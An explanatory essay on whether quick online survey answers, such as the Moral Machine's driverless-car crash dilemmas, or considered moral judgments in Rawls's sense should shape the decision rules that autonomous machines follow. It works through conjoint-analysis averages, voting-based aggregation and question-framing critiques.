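# Quick survey answers and considered moral judgments as sources of rules for machines

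## What separates a quick survey answer from a considered moral judgment?

A machine that acts without a person at the controls needs instructions for situations in which someone will come to harm whatever it does. Self-driving cars are the standard example, and programs that help decide who receives a donor kidney are another. Engineers can write the instructions from their own moral views or collect other people's, as AI researchers often do, usually by survey. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes the common procedure, called moral preference elicitation, in which researchers ask the people concerned to choose repeatedly between moral alternatives, model their preferences from the choices, and use the model to constrain the machine's goals. The best-known source of such choices is the Moral Machine, a website whose visitors decide who should die in imaginary driverless-car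 crashes. The method is now used well beyond cars, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a weakness in it will therefore affect every field that relies on it. Philosophers disagree about whether such answers should count at all, since people can also reach moral views slowly, after learning the facts and hearing the arguments.

### One crash, two answers

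*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) starts with a car that can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl or swerve right and kill an 80-year-old grandmother. If it does neither, it kills both.

Suppose two people answer the dilemma. Owen sees two pictures on his phone while waiting for a bus, taps the one in which the girl lives, and moves on to the next crash after four seconds. Marta spends an afternoon on the question. An engineer explains what the car's sensors can detect and how often they are wrong. She hears that the girl has her whole life ahead of her and is more innocent than almost any adult. She also hears that the IEEE, a large professional body of engineers, pledges its members not to discriminate by age, and that a reason to prefer one person isn't necessarily a legitimate one. Someone proposes that the car choose at random. Marta dislikes leaving a life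 to chance when there may be grounds for a choice. After arguing about it with a man of 79, she says that the car should spare the girl.

Owen and Marta gave the same answer, and their entries in a spreadsheet would be identical. Any difference between the two answers must lie in how each person reached theirs.

Owen gave a *quick response*, an answer given in seconds to an imagined dilemma, with nothing at stake and no one asking for reasons. Marta's answer is, or is close to, a *considered judgment*, which is a moral judgment made with the relevant facts, time to think, and no strong bias or self-interest. The term "considered judgment" comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who set stricter conditions than these.

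A considered judgment usually takes longer than a quick survey answer, but time is perhaps the least informative difference between them. Owen may have settled his view of the old and the young years ago and needed only four seconds to report it. Marta may have spent her afternoon hunting for support for whatever she felt at lunchtime, although the extra hours gave her a chance to reconsider. An article in The Conversation, published on the day the Moral Machine results appeared, calls clicks on online quizzes a great way to find out what people think "before they engage their judgment". The article argues that machines don't panic and could apply people's best judgments even in an emergency, so there is little sense in giving them people's first ones.

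Owen and Marta also differ in the information they can get. Owen's pictures show either a girl or a woman who will certainly die. On a real road, it may be unclear whether the figure ahead is a child or a small adult, whether the impact would kill or injure, and whether swerving at that speed would work. Marta can ask about these things and change her mind when she hears the answer.

It is harder to say whether Owen's lack of a stake in the case makes his answer better or worse. He loses nothing if he answers badly, so he has no incentive to take care. But he also gains nothing from either answer, which is what people normally want from a judge. An heir of the grandmother would think much harder about the case but would be a worse person to ask, because the heir could gain from the answer.

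Nobody asked Owen for his reasons. He may have thought of the girl's remaining years or of his own daughter, or he may have tapped the girl's picture because it was nearer his thumb. An engineer who wants to extend his answer to a case with a boy of 15 and a man of 60 needs to know which of these explains his choice, and she can't learn that from the tap alone.

Finally, Owen answered one case, but a machine needs a rule that covers many. A choice that looks sensible once can look different as a policy. In Lin's example, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet seems right because he is more likely to survive. But if every car followed that rule, riders who protected themselves would become the preferred targets, and some might stop wearing helmets. A person who looks only at the single crash has no reason to consider these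 effects.

### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for a reasonable way to decide whose interest should give way when interests conflict. He proposed testing moral principles against people's verdicts on cases, so he had to specify whose verdicts would count and when they should be given.

Rawls first describes who counts as a competent moral judge. Such a judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case and as much about the world as an average person can be expected to know. The judge must also be reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reopen a settled opinion, and knowing one's own prejudices well enough to correct for them, without concluding that correction is futile. Finally, the judge needs sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience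 where possible and otherwise from imagination, and must consider each interest as carefully as if it were the judge's own. This last requirement is hard to meet in Lin's crash, because Owen has been eight but can only imagine being 80.

Rawls deliberately left the judge's conclusions off this list. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them, and the argument would be circular if judges had to accept those principles to count as competent. Marta therefore gets no more credit for siding with the girl than Owen would for siding with the grandmother.

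Competent people also judge badly on occasion, so Rawls adds seven conditions on the judgment itself:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests. This excludes hypothetical cases, and Rawls would rather have cases that are not especially difficult and that ordinary life is likely to produce.
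4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the answer.
6. The answer is stable: competent judges give the same one to similar cases at other times and places. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and a third can't say, none of their answers counts.
7. The judge did not get the answer by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a verdict derived from a principle can't serve as a test of it.

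Owen meets more of these conditions than one might expect. He is anonymous and has nothing to win, so he satisfies the two conditions on personal interest about as well as a magistrate does. He also applied no theory, although Rawls warns that by "intuitive" he does not mean impulsive, and that an intuitive judgment may follow a long inquiry. Owen plainly fails the conditions on the facts and the hearing. Nobody can say whether he felt certain, because he could have tapped the same answer out of indifference or deep conviction. Marta had her hearing, but if she had simply applied the IEEE's pledge and refused to weigh age, she would have broken the rule against consciously applying principles. Both fail the ban on hypothetical cases, since the girl and the grandmother do not exist.

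Taken literally, then, the 1951 list rules out every answer to an imagined crash, however long anyone thinks about it, which seems too strict. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) does not exclude imagined cases. It defines considered judgments as those people make under conditions favourable to their sense of justice, when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, or when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Asking Marta about the rule instead of the crash would also meet the stricter version, because passengers, pedestrians and cyclists have a real conflict of interest over how manufacturers program their cars, even if no car ever meets Lin's pair.

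In Rawls's 1951 paper, a considered judgment states which interest should prevail, given the facts, without giving reasons. The judge looks for reasons during the inquiry beforehand, and the disposition to look for them is part of the judge's character. The paper therefore doesn't support distinguishing a considered judgment from a quick answer by whether reasons are attached.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, remark that few ordinary people answering a survey would come close to being Rawls's competent judge. That seems right, but more because of the survey than the people. Rawls required normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge and some intellectual honesty, and an ordinary respondent could probably meet that standard if given an afternoon to think about the question.

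### Why the rule comes before the crash

A *decision rule* is an instruction, fixed in advance, that determines what a machine does in a class of cases. Lin describes it as a cost function, an algorithm that calculates the expected cost of each available manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest. Engineers can measure braking distances and estimate the chance of a death, but someone has to stipulate how much worse it is to hit one person than another, because engineers can't measure that.

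A small calculation shows what the stipulation involves. The article in The Conversation asks how to weigh a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Write *c* for the cost that the rule assigns to the child's death and *p* for the cost of the pensioner's. Endangering the child then has an expected cost of 0.1*c*, and endangering the pensioner has an expected cost of 0.5*p*. The car will endanger the child unless *c* is more than five times *p*. Owen's tap shows, at most, that he puts *c* above *p*. It gives no hint whether the ratio is 1.1 or 50, so it doesn't settle this case at all. (Neither does Marta's verdict, unless someone thought to ask her *how much* more the girl's life should count.)

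The weights have to be in place before the crash because nobody can supply them during it. According to Lin, a typical accident allows one to two seconds to react, while a distracted driver may need up to 40 seconds to grasp the situation again. Engineers can't avoid the problem by declining to write a rule, because "brake and stay in the lane" is also a rule, and it may be a bad one on a wet road or with a truck close behind.

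Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* objects to discussing autonomous cars through crash dilemmas. These dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one, and the piece argues that the puzzle makes it harder to understand how autonomous cars work and how much influence people have over what the cars do. This is a fair warning about realism, and a carmaker may never write an instruction about girls and grandmothers. But a car that brakes for a cyclist, and so accepts a slightly higher risk of being hit from behind, already trades one person's safety against another's. As Lin says, any such trade contains a value judgment about the relative weights. Those weights are set before the car is driven, whether an engineer typed them in or a model learned them from survey answers.

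This changes what people can offer as an excuse. People readily forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic, and the law makes some allowance too. Under a North Carolina jury instruction, UNC School of Government's *Negligence Issue—Doctrine of Sudden Emergency* (2022), people who face sudden danger through no negligence of their own need not show the judgment that the law would require if they had more time. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, Lin's 2013 article in The Atlantic, argues that a programmer, who does have more time, bears more of the responsibility for a bad outcome because the programmer's act is premeditated and the driver's is a reflex. Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident* quotes Lin as saying that the same manoeuvre, written into the software beforehand, "looks more like premeditated homicide".

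The argument also applies to Owen. A driver's haste is excusable because conditions on the road force her to decide quickly, but nothing forced Owen, or whoever collected his answer, to hurry. A company that copied his four-second answer into software that will run for years would bring haste back into the one part of the process where nobody has to rush.

### Two kinds of authority

Owen's answer may still deserve some weight in setting the rule, because a judgment can deserve weight for more than one reason. *Epistemic authority* is the weight a judgment has because it is likely to be correct or well justified. *Democratic authority* is the weight it has because it comes from the people who must live under the rule.

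Suppose a hill town votes, after a month of public debate, that its driverless shuttles must brake hard for every obstacle and never steer around one, because the voters believe braking is always safest. The town's engineer knows that on the wet road down to the station, with traffic close behind, hard braking will injure more people than steering would. The vote has democratic authority but very little epistemic authority, because it rests on a mistaken belief about safety. If the engineer secretly loads a better rule, the shuttles will run on a better-informed judgment that the town never approved.

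People can be wrong about morals as well as facts. Savulescu and colleagues argue, for example, that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group, however strong it is. They still think that a policy in a liberal democracy is legitimate only if the public has some role in shaping it. They also argue that a match with public preferences is at least one reason in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

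Marta's judgment has the better claim to be believed, although she is only one person and nobody elected her. Her judgment could also still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that a person can have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly and still make a gross mistake with full confidence.

Quick answers like Owen's seem to have a democratic advantage, since a website can collect millions of them. The size of that advantage is disputable, because visitors to a website are not the same group as the people who will live with the cars in any given country. The article in The Conversation also argues that democracy consists in citizens justifying their choices to one another, which a count of clicks leaves out. A ballot paper has no room for reasons either, and no one calls an election void because some voters decided in the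 booth. But unlike Owen, who answered while waiting for a bus, a voter knows that the result will bind her and her neighbours, and she has usually sat through a campaign.

The question is whether quick survey answers have any authority, either as evidence of what is right or as a democratic choice, over the rule a machine must follow when someone will be harmed. Perhaps only judgments that people reach after getting information, taking time and hearing arguments have that authority.

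## How did the Moral Machine turn clicks into numbers, and numbers into a rule?

The Moral Machine collected millions of answers like Owen's tap. A team centred on the MIT Media Lab launched the website in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The team used these decisions to estimate what people around the world prefer. Some of its members also worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to build a program that picks whom a car should spare.

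### What visitors did

Each visitor saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20 that included children, elderly people, athletes, executives, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The site asked what the self-driving car should do, and the visitor tapped one of the two outcomes. Visitors could choose whether to press a button that opened a written description of the victims. They had no option to ask the car to treat the groups equally.

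The researchers wanted to measure nine attributes at once:

- species (humans or pets)
- number of lives
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status
- whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally
- whether the car must swerve to spare them

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 included two for each of the first six attributes, such as age and gender, while the last three attributes varied at random. The generator could produce about 26 million different dilemmas, so even a frequent visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

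At the end of a session the site showed visitors which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share the result with friends, which helped the site spread. They could also fill in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 of the roughly 2.3 million visitors did.

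Awad and colleagues concede that their participants were not selected to be representative, but they argue that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and testing nine attributes in each would be close to impossible. They add that their participants probably resemble the connected, tech-minded people who would buy driverless cars first. That may be true, but the rule will also apply to pedestrians who have never been online.

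### From taps to an average

The team used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, to separate the effects of the nine attributes. Its standard measure, the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute of a character changes and the others vary. The measure comes from political science, where *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* applied it to choices between candidates and attitudes toward immigrants.

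To see how the calculation works, suppose visitors make 20 choices between a young pedestrian and an old one. In ten of the dilemmas, the young one is crossing on green and the old one on red, and in the other ten the signals are reversed.

| Dilemma | Young one spared | Old one spared |
|---|---|---|
| Young on green, old on red (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Young on red, old on green (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Total (20) | 15 | 5 |

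The young pedestrian survives in 15 of 20 cases, a probability of 0.75, and the old one in 5 of 20, or 0.25. The AMCE for youth is the difference, 0.50. The same 20 taps also give an AMCE for crossing legally. The pedestrian on green survives in 9 + 4 = 13 cases and the one on red in 7, so this AMCE is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The method is attractive because each tap provides information about several attributes.

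The result also depends on the mix of dilemmas. The AMCE for youth would be 0.80 if the site had shown only the first kind and 0.20 if it had shown only the second, even with visitors' views unchanged. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, warns researchers not to give every combination of attributes the same frequency without a justification. The Moral Machine's dilemmas came from a generator designed to cover nine attributes efficiently, so the averages describe what people would choose across the generator's crashes. There is no reason to expect real crashes to contain executives, dogs and red lights in the same proportions.

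### The published results

The three strongest preferences in the data were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, Awad and colleagues report a difference of 0.49 between the probability of sparing the younger group and the probability of sparing the older one. Exactly one group survives in a dilemma that sets the two against each other, so the probabilities must add up to 1. They are therefore about 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the old, which means the younger group survived about three times in four.

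The figure of 0.49 does not mean that 49% of visitors favour the young. We also can't tell from it, any more than from Owen's single tap, how much more a child's death should count than a pensioner's.

The standard error of the age figure is only 0.0008 because the sample is very large. It measures only how much the figure would vary by chance across samples of similar visitors. It doesn't account for who came to the site or whether they meant their answers.

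Visitors showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men and executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues judge the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for keeping the car on course too weak to matter much for policy. Among people who completed the survey, no demographic trait reversed any preference. Male respondents, for instance, also favored sparing women, but less strongly than female respondents did.

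Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, standardised each country's nine AMCEs and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

- The *Western* cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The *Eastern* cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The *Southern* cluster consists of Latin American countries, together with France and some territories that France once governed.

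The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The team standardised the scores, so they show where a country stands relative to the others. A low Eastern score for youth therefore means a weaker preference than elsewhere, and does not by itself show that people there would spare the old. Some country profiles are also rough. The smallest country in the analysis had 101 respondents, and if each finished one session, its figure for age is based on about 200 choices.

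The profiles correlate with other facts about the countries. People in countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and people in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues take such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable even though the visitors selected themselves. The correlations do make it hard to believe that people tapped at random, but an answer can reflect something real about a society without being one a machine should act on. The team suggests that living with inequality may affect people's moral preferences, which would explain the status result. If so, software built on those preferences would carry that inequality into how cars treat pedestrians.

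### When the average and the majority disagree

The AMCE for youth can be positive even if most people don't want cars to spare the young. Suppose Owen spares the young pedestrian every time. Two other visitors, Ines and Tom, care mainly about who is obeying the signal, and when there is no signal, they spare the old pedestrian. Owen's consistent choices can make the average positive, although the other two prefer to spare the old.

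| Dilemma | Owen | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young on green, old on red | young | young | young |
| Young on red, old on green | young | old | old |
| No signal | young | old | old |

The young pedestrian is spared in five of the nine choices and the old one in four, so the AMCE for youth is 5/9 − 4/9, or about +0.11. Yet two of the three visitors prefer to spare the old when everything else is equal. Owen outweighs them because he bases all his answers on age, while they base only some of theirs on it. The AMCE mixes the direction of a preference with its intensity, meaning how often it prevails over other considerations.

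*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the problem is general, since the AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference even when every respondent is rational. Imai reproduces its example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care more about party but prefer a man within either party. The other two care more about gender and prefer women. Men win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman, but the AMCE for being a man is −1/15.

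Defenders of the measure accept the arithmetic but reply that the AMCE correctly gives an attribute's average effect on a candidate's vote share, which is what people who study elections usually want to know. According to Imai, the two sides agree about what the number is but disagree about whether it is useful. The defenders also have a point about intensity, because if researchers counted only how many people held each preference, a mild one that nearly everyone shared and nobody acted on would look like the strongest in the data.

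We can roughly calculate how much this could matter for the Moral Machine. Take visitors who answer consistently and who would spare the old, other things being equal. If the site distributes the other attributes evenly between the two sides, these visitors can spare the young in at most half of their dilemmas, because every case in which a green light leads them to spare the young has a mirror image in which the light favours the old. If everyone else always spares the young, and all visitors answer the same number of dilemmas, the AMCE is at most 1 minus the share of visitors who lean towards the old. With an AMCE of 0.49, that share is at most 51%, and it can be that high only if the other 49% never spared the old. This is hardly credible, so most visitors probably did prefer to spare the young. The limit is much looser for weaker average preferences, such as the one for women over men,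 so a majority of visitors could more easily have leaned the other way.

A minister who wants to tell parliament that most people favour a rule needs to know what share of people favour it. The AMCE supports a different claim, about how the taps would divide, on average, over a particular set of crashes.

### A rule made from the clicks

A car needs a rule that takes a particular set of victims and returns a choice, which an AMCE does not do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a rule from the Moral Machine's raw answers in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They reasoned that because philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, a machine might instead use an approximation that society agrees on. They intended the rule as a last resort, for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law doesn't settle who should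 be spared.

They describe four steps. The first is to collect choices. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an earlier and smaller set than the one in the 2018 article.

The second step is to make a model of each person. The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls survive and whether the survivors are passengers, and gives the person a weight for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding them up gives the outcome a score. People don't always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model adds some randomness:

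P(choose *x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as *x*'s score increases relative to the other's. The program searches for the weights that make the person's taps most likely.

Suppose Owen's weights are 1.2 for a girl and 0.4 for an elderly woman. The difference is 0.8, so his model spares the girl with a probability of about 0.79. Ines's weights are 0.3 and 0.5, and Tom's are 0.3 and 0.6, so their models spare the girl with probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.38.

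The third step averages everyone's weights into one summary model. The researchers do this beforehand because a car can't evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second. For the three visitors, the average weight is 0.6 for the girl and 0.5 for the elderly woman.

In the fourth step, the program treats the summary model as if it were a population of voters and applies a voting rule to it. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their model the choice among the usual rules makes no difference, because the outcome with the highest average score is always an acceptable winner. The car therefore only needs to compare 0.6 with 0.5, and it chooses the outcome in which the girl lives.

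Two of the three individual models favoured the elderly woman. The voting rules agree with one another only because they are applied after the averaging, in which Owen's strong weight has more effect than the two mild ones combined. That may be the right way to combine moral views, since strength of conviction might deserve to count. But most people who hear that a car follows a vote would expect each person to have one vote.

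In tests on the Moral Machine data, the program picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. One averaged model is thus a good substitute for 1.3 million separate ones. But these accuracy figures don't measure how often the program picks what real people would pick. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they couldn't test this, because nobody knows what the actual 1.3 million visitors would choose together in a new dilemma.

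There is some reason to doubt the individual models. In a simulation with ten attributes, where the researchers knew the true weights, learning from 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and learning from 100 raised this to 92.4%. With the Moral Machine data, the program had to estimate 23 weights from about 14 comparisons per person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which reuses the data, states that models of individual respondents have low accuracy.

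One remedy is to assume that the weights of a group's members vary around a common average, so that other people's answers fill the gaps in one person's. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) describes such a model and compares it with a neural network on simulated visitors. Briefly retraining the network on eight of a person's own answers did not significantly improve its predictions. It had learned the group's morality, and eight answers were too few for it to learn how the individual differed. A prediction of what "Owen" would want may therefore largely reflect what the people around him want.

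Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They write that visitors may be poorly informed or may not think long enough, though they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the program combines the models. They ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they note that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

Their method doesn't depend on quick responses, however. Some of the same researchers applied it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who all knew the work. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The paper also describes a parallel project on kidney exchange, in which 289 online workers compared eight simplified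 types of patient, and the resulting weights broke ties between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues caution that if people choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as highly.

Later work has mostly examined the averaging. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) studies which voting rules have the right properties for such a scheme. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask what happens to minorities. Suppose seven people in ten care only about age and three in ten only about the traffic signal, each with a weight of 1. The average model gives age a weight of 0.7 and the signal 0.3. Whenever a young pedestrian on red faces an old one on green, the young one survives, so the three in ten lose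 every such dispute. Real weights vary more, and a minority will sometimes win. But Feffer and colleagues find that when there are two groups whose members agree among themselves, the minority wins less than its proportionate share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. The three in ten could report a weight of 3 instead of 1, which would raise the signal's average to 0.9 and win them every dispute until the majority exaggerated too. Feffer and colleagues find that this competition may never settle, and that when it does reach a stable outcome of the simplest kind, the majority always wins. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate because their answers didn't control any cars, but they would have a reason if their answers began to be used that way.

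*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* proposes a different fix. It models each country instead of each person, because this gives more accurate predictions, and uses voting rules designed to give minorities their share over a series of decisions. It warns that its results do not show that anyone should use such models in applications or to automate moral reasoning.

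### The argument from public acceptance

Awad and colleagues are more cautious about their results than the voting program might suggest. Their main argument is the practical one that driverless cars will bring their benefits only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road. People who find the cars' moral rules repugnant may do neither. Ethicists could agree on the ideal rules, but their work would be useless if citizens rejected those rules and stayed with ordinary cars. The team concludes that anyone who designs such rules should at least know what the public thinks.

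Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected distinctions by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no special status must be ready to explain why, and must expect a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices children, but they don't call the commission wrong or conclude that policymakers must obey the public. They also write that policymakers should not treat data from an unrepresentative sample as the final word, and hope that governments will organise inclusive public consultations.

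Members of the team later repeated the point in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, calling the proper role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable" and saying that what is popular is not always right. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues again defended surveys as a way to learn what citizens expect and to avoid a backlash that would delay useful technology.

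In one bolder passage near its end, the 2018 article describes machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what is right and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That goes well beyond finding out what the public thinks, and it is closer to what the voting program does. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan co-wrote both the article and the paper on that program. A reader could reasonably be unsure how much authority the team wanted the answers to have.

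The cautious version of the argument is sound, but it treats the answers only as a forecast of how people will react, which gives them no epistemic or democratic authority. A carmaker could use the forecast while believing that the public is mistaken. The argument applies equally to preferences that nobody would defend. If buyers would refuse a car that didn't favour executives over homeless people, the carmaker would need to know that too.

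The data have an obvious gap as a forecast of how people would react to a car's rule. Visitors chose which of two groups a car should spare, but the dilemmas didn't measure whether they would refuse to ride in a car that ignored age, or campaign against one. A person can prefer to save the girl without minding much if the car brakes in a straight line for everyone. Reactions may also depend on whether anyone has explained the rule, and choices made before any explanation can't show that. Awad and colleagues expect that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed real people, and they offer their figures as a baseline for measuring the change.

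## How far do the answers depend on the way the question is put?

The Moral Machine gave Owen no way to say that a car should ignore age. If he would prefer such a car, millions of answers like his may not describe the rule people want. Researchers have since changed the options, the wording, the pictures and the role people take when they answer, to see which results stay the same.

### Adding a third option

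Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that people favored some lives over others in the Moral Machine because it gave them no option to treat lives equally. For their first study, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and kept the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. They asked about eight of the Moral Machine's nine attributes, one at a time, leaving out the choice between humans and pets. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should be programmed to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The other group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

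When respondents had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Answers about age shifted in the same direction, but less. According to figures from the study's supplement, given by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, 96.1% saved children over elderly people when they had to choose. When equal treatment was available, 77.3% chose it and 22.2% still chose the children.

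A person can consistently think that gender shouldn't count and still pick the women if the only other option is to pick the men. A *forced choice*, which offers two outcomes and no way to treat the parties equally or to abstain, records only that person's second preference. Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger with race. If a website made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want racist cars on the road.

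The two-option answers also look much more lopsided than the Moral Machine's. In the Moral Machine, the average effect for gender was only 0.12, so women survived in about 56% of the dilemmas that set them against men. A red light or the car's lane often outweighed a slight preference for women in those dilemmas, whereas the two-option questions included no competing factors.

In their second study, Bigman and Gray gave 843 Americans from an online panel a blunter third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Obeying the law was the exception, since 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were crossing legally.

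In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only structural features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk and whether the car must swerve. The other also used personal features, such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features. But the study was itself a forced choice between two packages. A respondent who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by the idea of sparing executives could rule out status only by rejecting all the personal features. The 89.9% therefore doesn't measure how many people object to the use of age in particular.

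### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that the method of measurement can affect the results. They object mainly to the wording of the third option in the first study. The other two options mention killing, while the third speaks only of treating lives equally, so a hurried reader might think that nobody dies. They point out that an equally accurate wording would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also note that the blunter wording of the second study reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

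The objection has some force. In the first study, 39.7% said that a car should treat a larger and a smaller group equally. It is hard to believe that so many people would hold that view after considering whether one person or five should die. Many had probably chosen "equally" because it sounded good, without asking what it would mean on the road. In the second study, which used the new wording, the figure was 17.9%. But that study also used a different kind of sample, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. The share who favored equal treatment by gender fell by only about five points and stayed above 90%, so the wording can't explain away that result.

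Awad and colleagues add that visitors to the Moral Machine could have expressed a belief in age-blind cars by ignoring age. Every dilemma had at least two differences, so a visitor could decide by the traffic signal or the lane. If millions had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data. This is true, but it is a lot to expect of someone answering casually. The first study by Bigman and Gray suggests that people don't ignore age when the groups differ in nothing else. If the 77.3% who favoured equality had tossed a coin when forced to choose, about 61% of the two-option group would have saved the children. The actual figure was 96.1%. So, assuming the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 73% of people would treat young and old equally if they could and save the young if they couldn't.

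The reply's new evidence comes from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle or move it there. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 visitors, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

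Respondents' final slider positions confirmed strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common position was equal treatment. In the dilemmas, people had favoured executives over homeless people, but on the slider they mostly chose to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had picked up an implicit bias that these people would not want a car to act on.

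However, the sliders didn't start in the middle. The site set each one to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers they had just given. If Owen had saved the young in most of his dilemmas, his age slider started near the baby. Paulo and colleagues suspect that visitors were reluctant to contradict their earlier choices, and note that many people moved the age slider towards the middle without reaching it. Awad and colleagues also looked only at people who had moved the slider in question, and found similar results. This doesn't remove the problem, because people who move a slider may still be influenced by where it started.

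Agreement between sliders and dilemmas is therefore weak evidence, since the starting positions would have produced some agreement even among people with no settled views. The result for status is better evidence because it goes against the starting positions. It also slightly strengthens the team's case on age, because visitors were evidently willing to overrule the estimate when they disliked what it implied, and most of them didn't overrule it for age. A fair test would start the sliders at random positions and label the middle to make clear whether it means "ignore age" or "no opinion".

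### What remains open about age

Even a respondent who sincerely chooses equality hasn't told an engineer what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose it want *impartiality*, meaning that certain facts about the victims must not influence the decision. Several rules meet that requirement, but they kill different people. A car that must hit either a man or a woman could ignore gender by choosing at random, by alternating between swerving and staying on course from one accident to the next, or by always staying on course.

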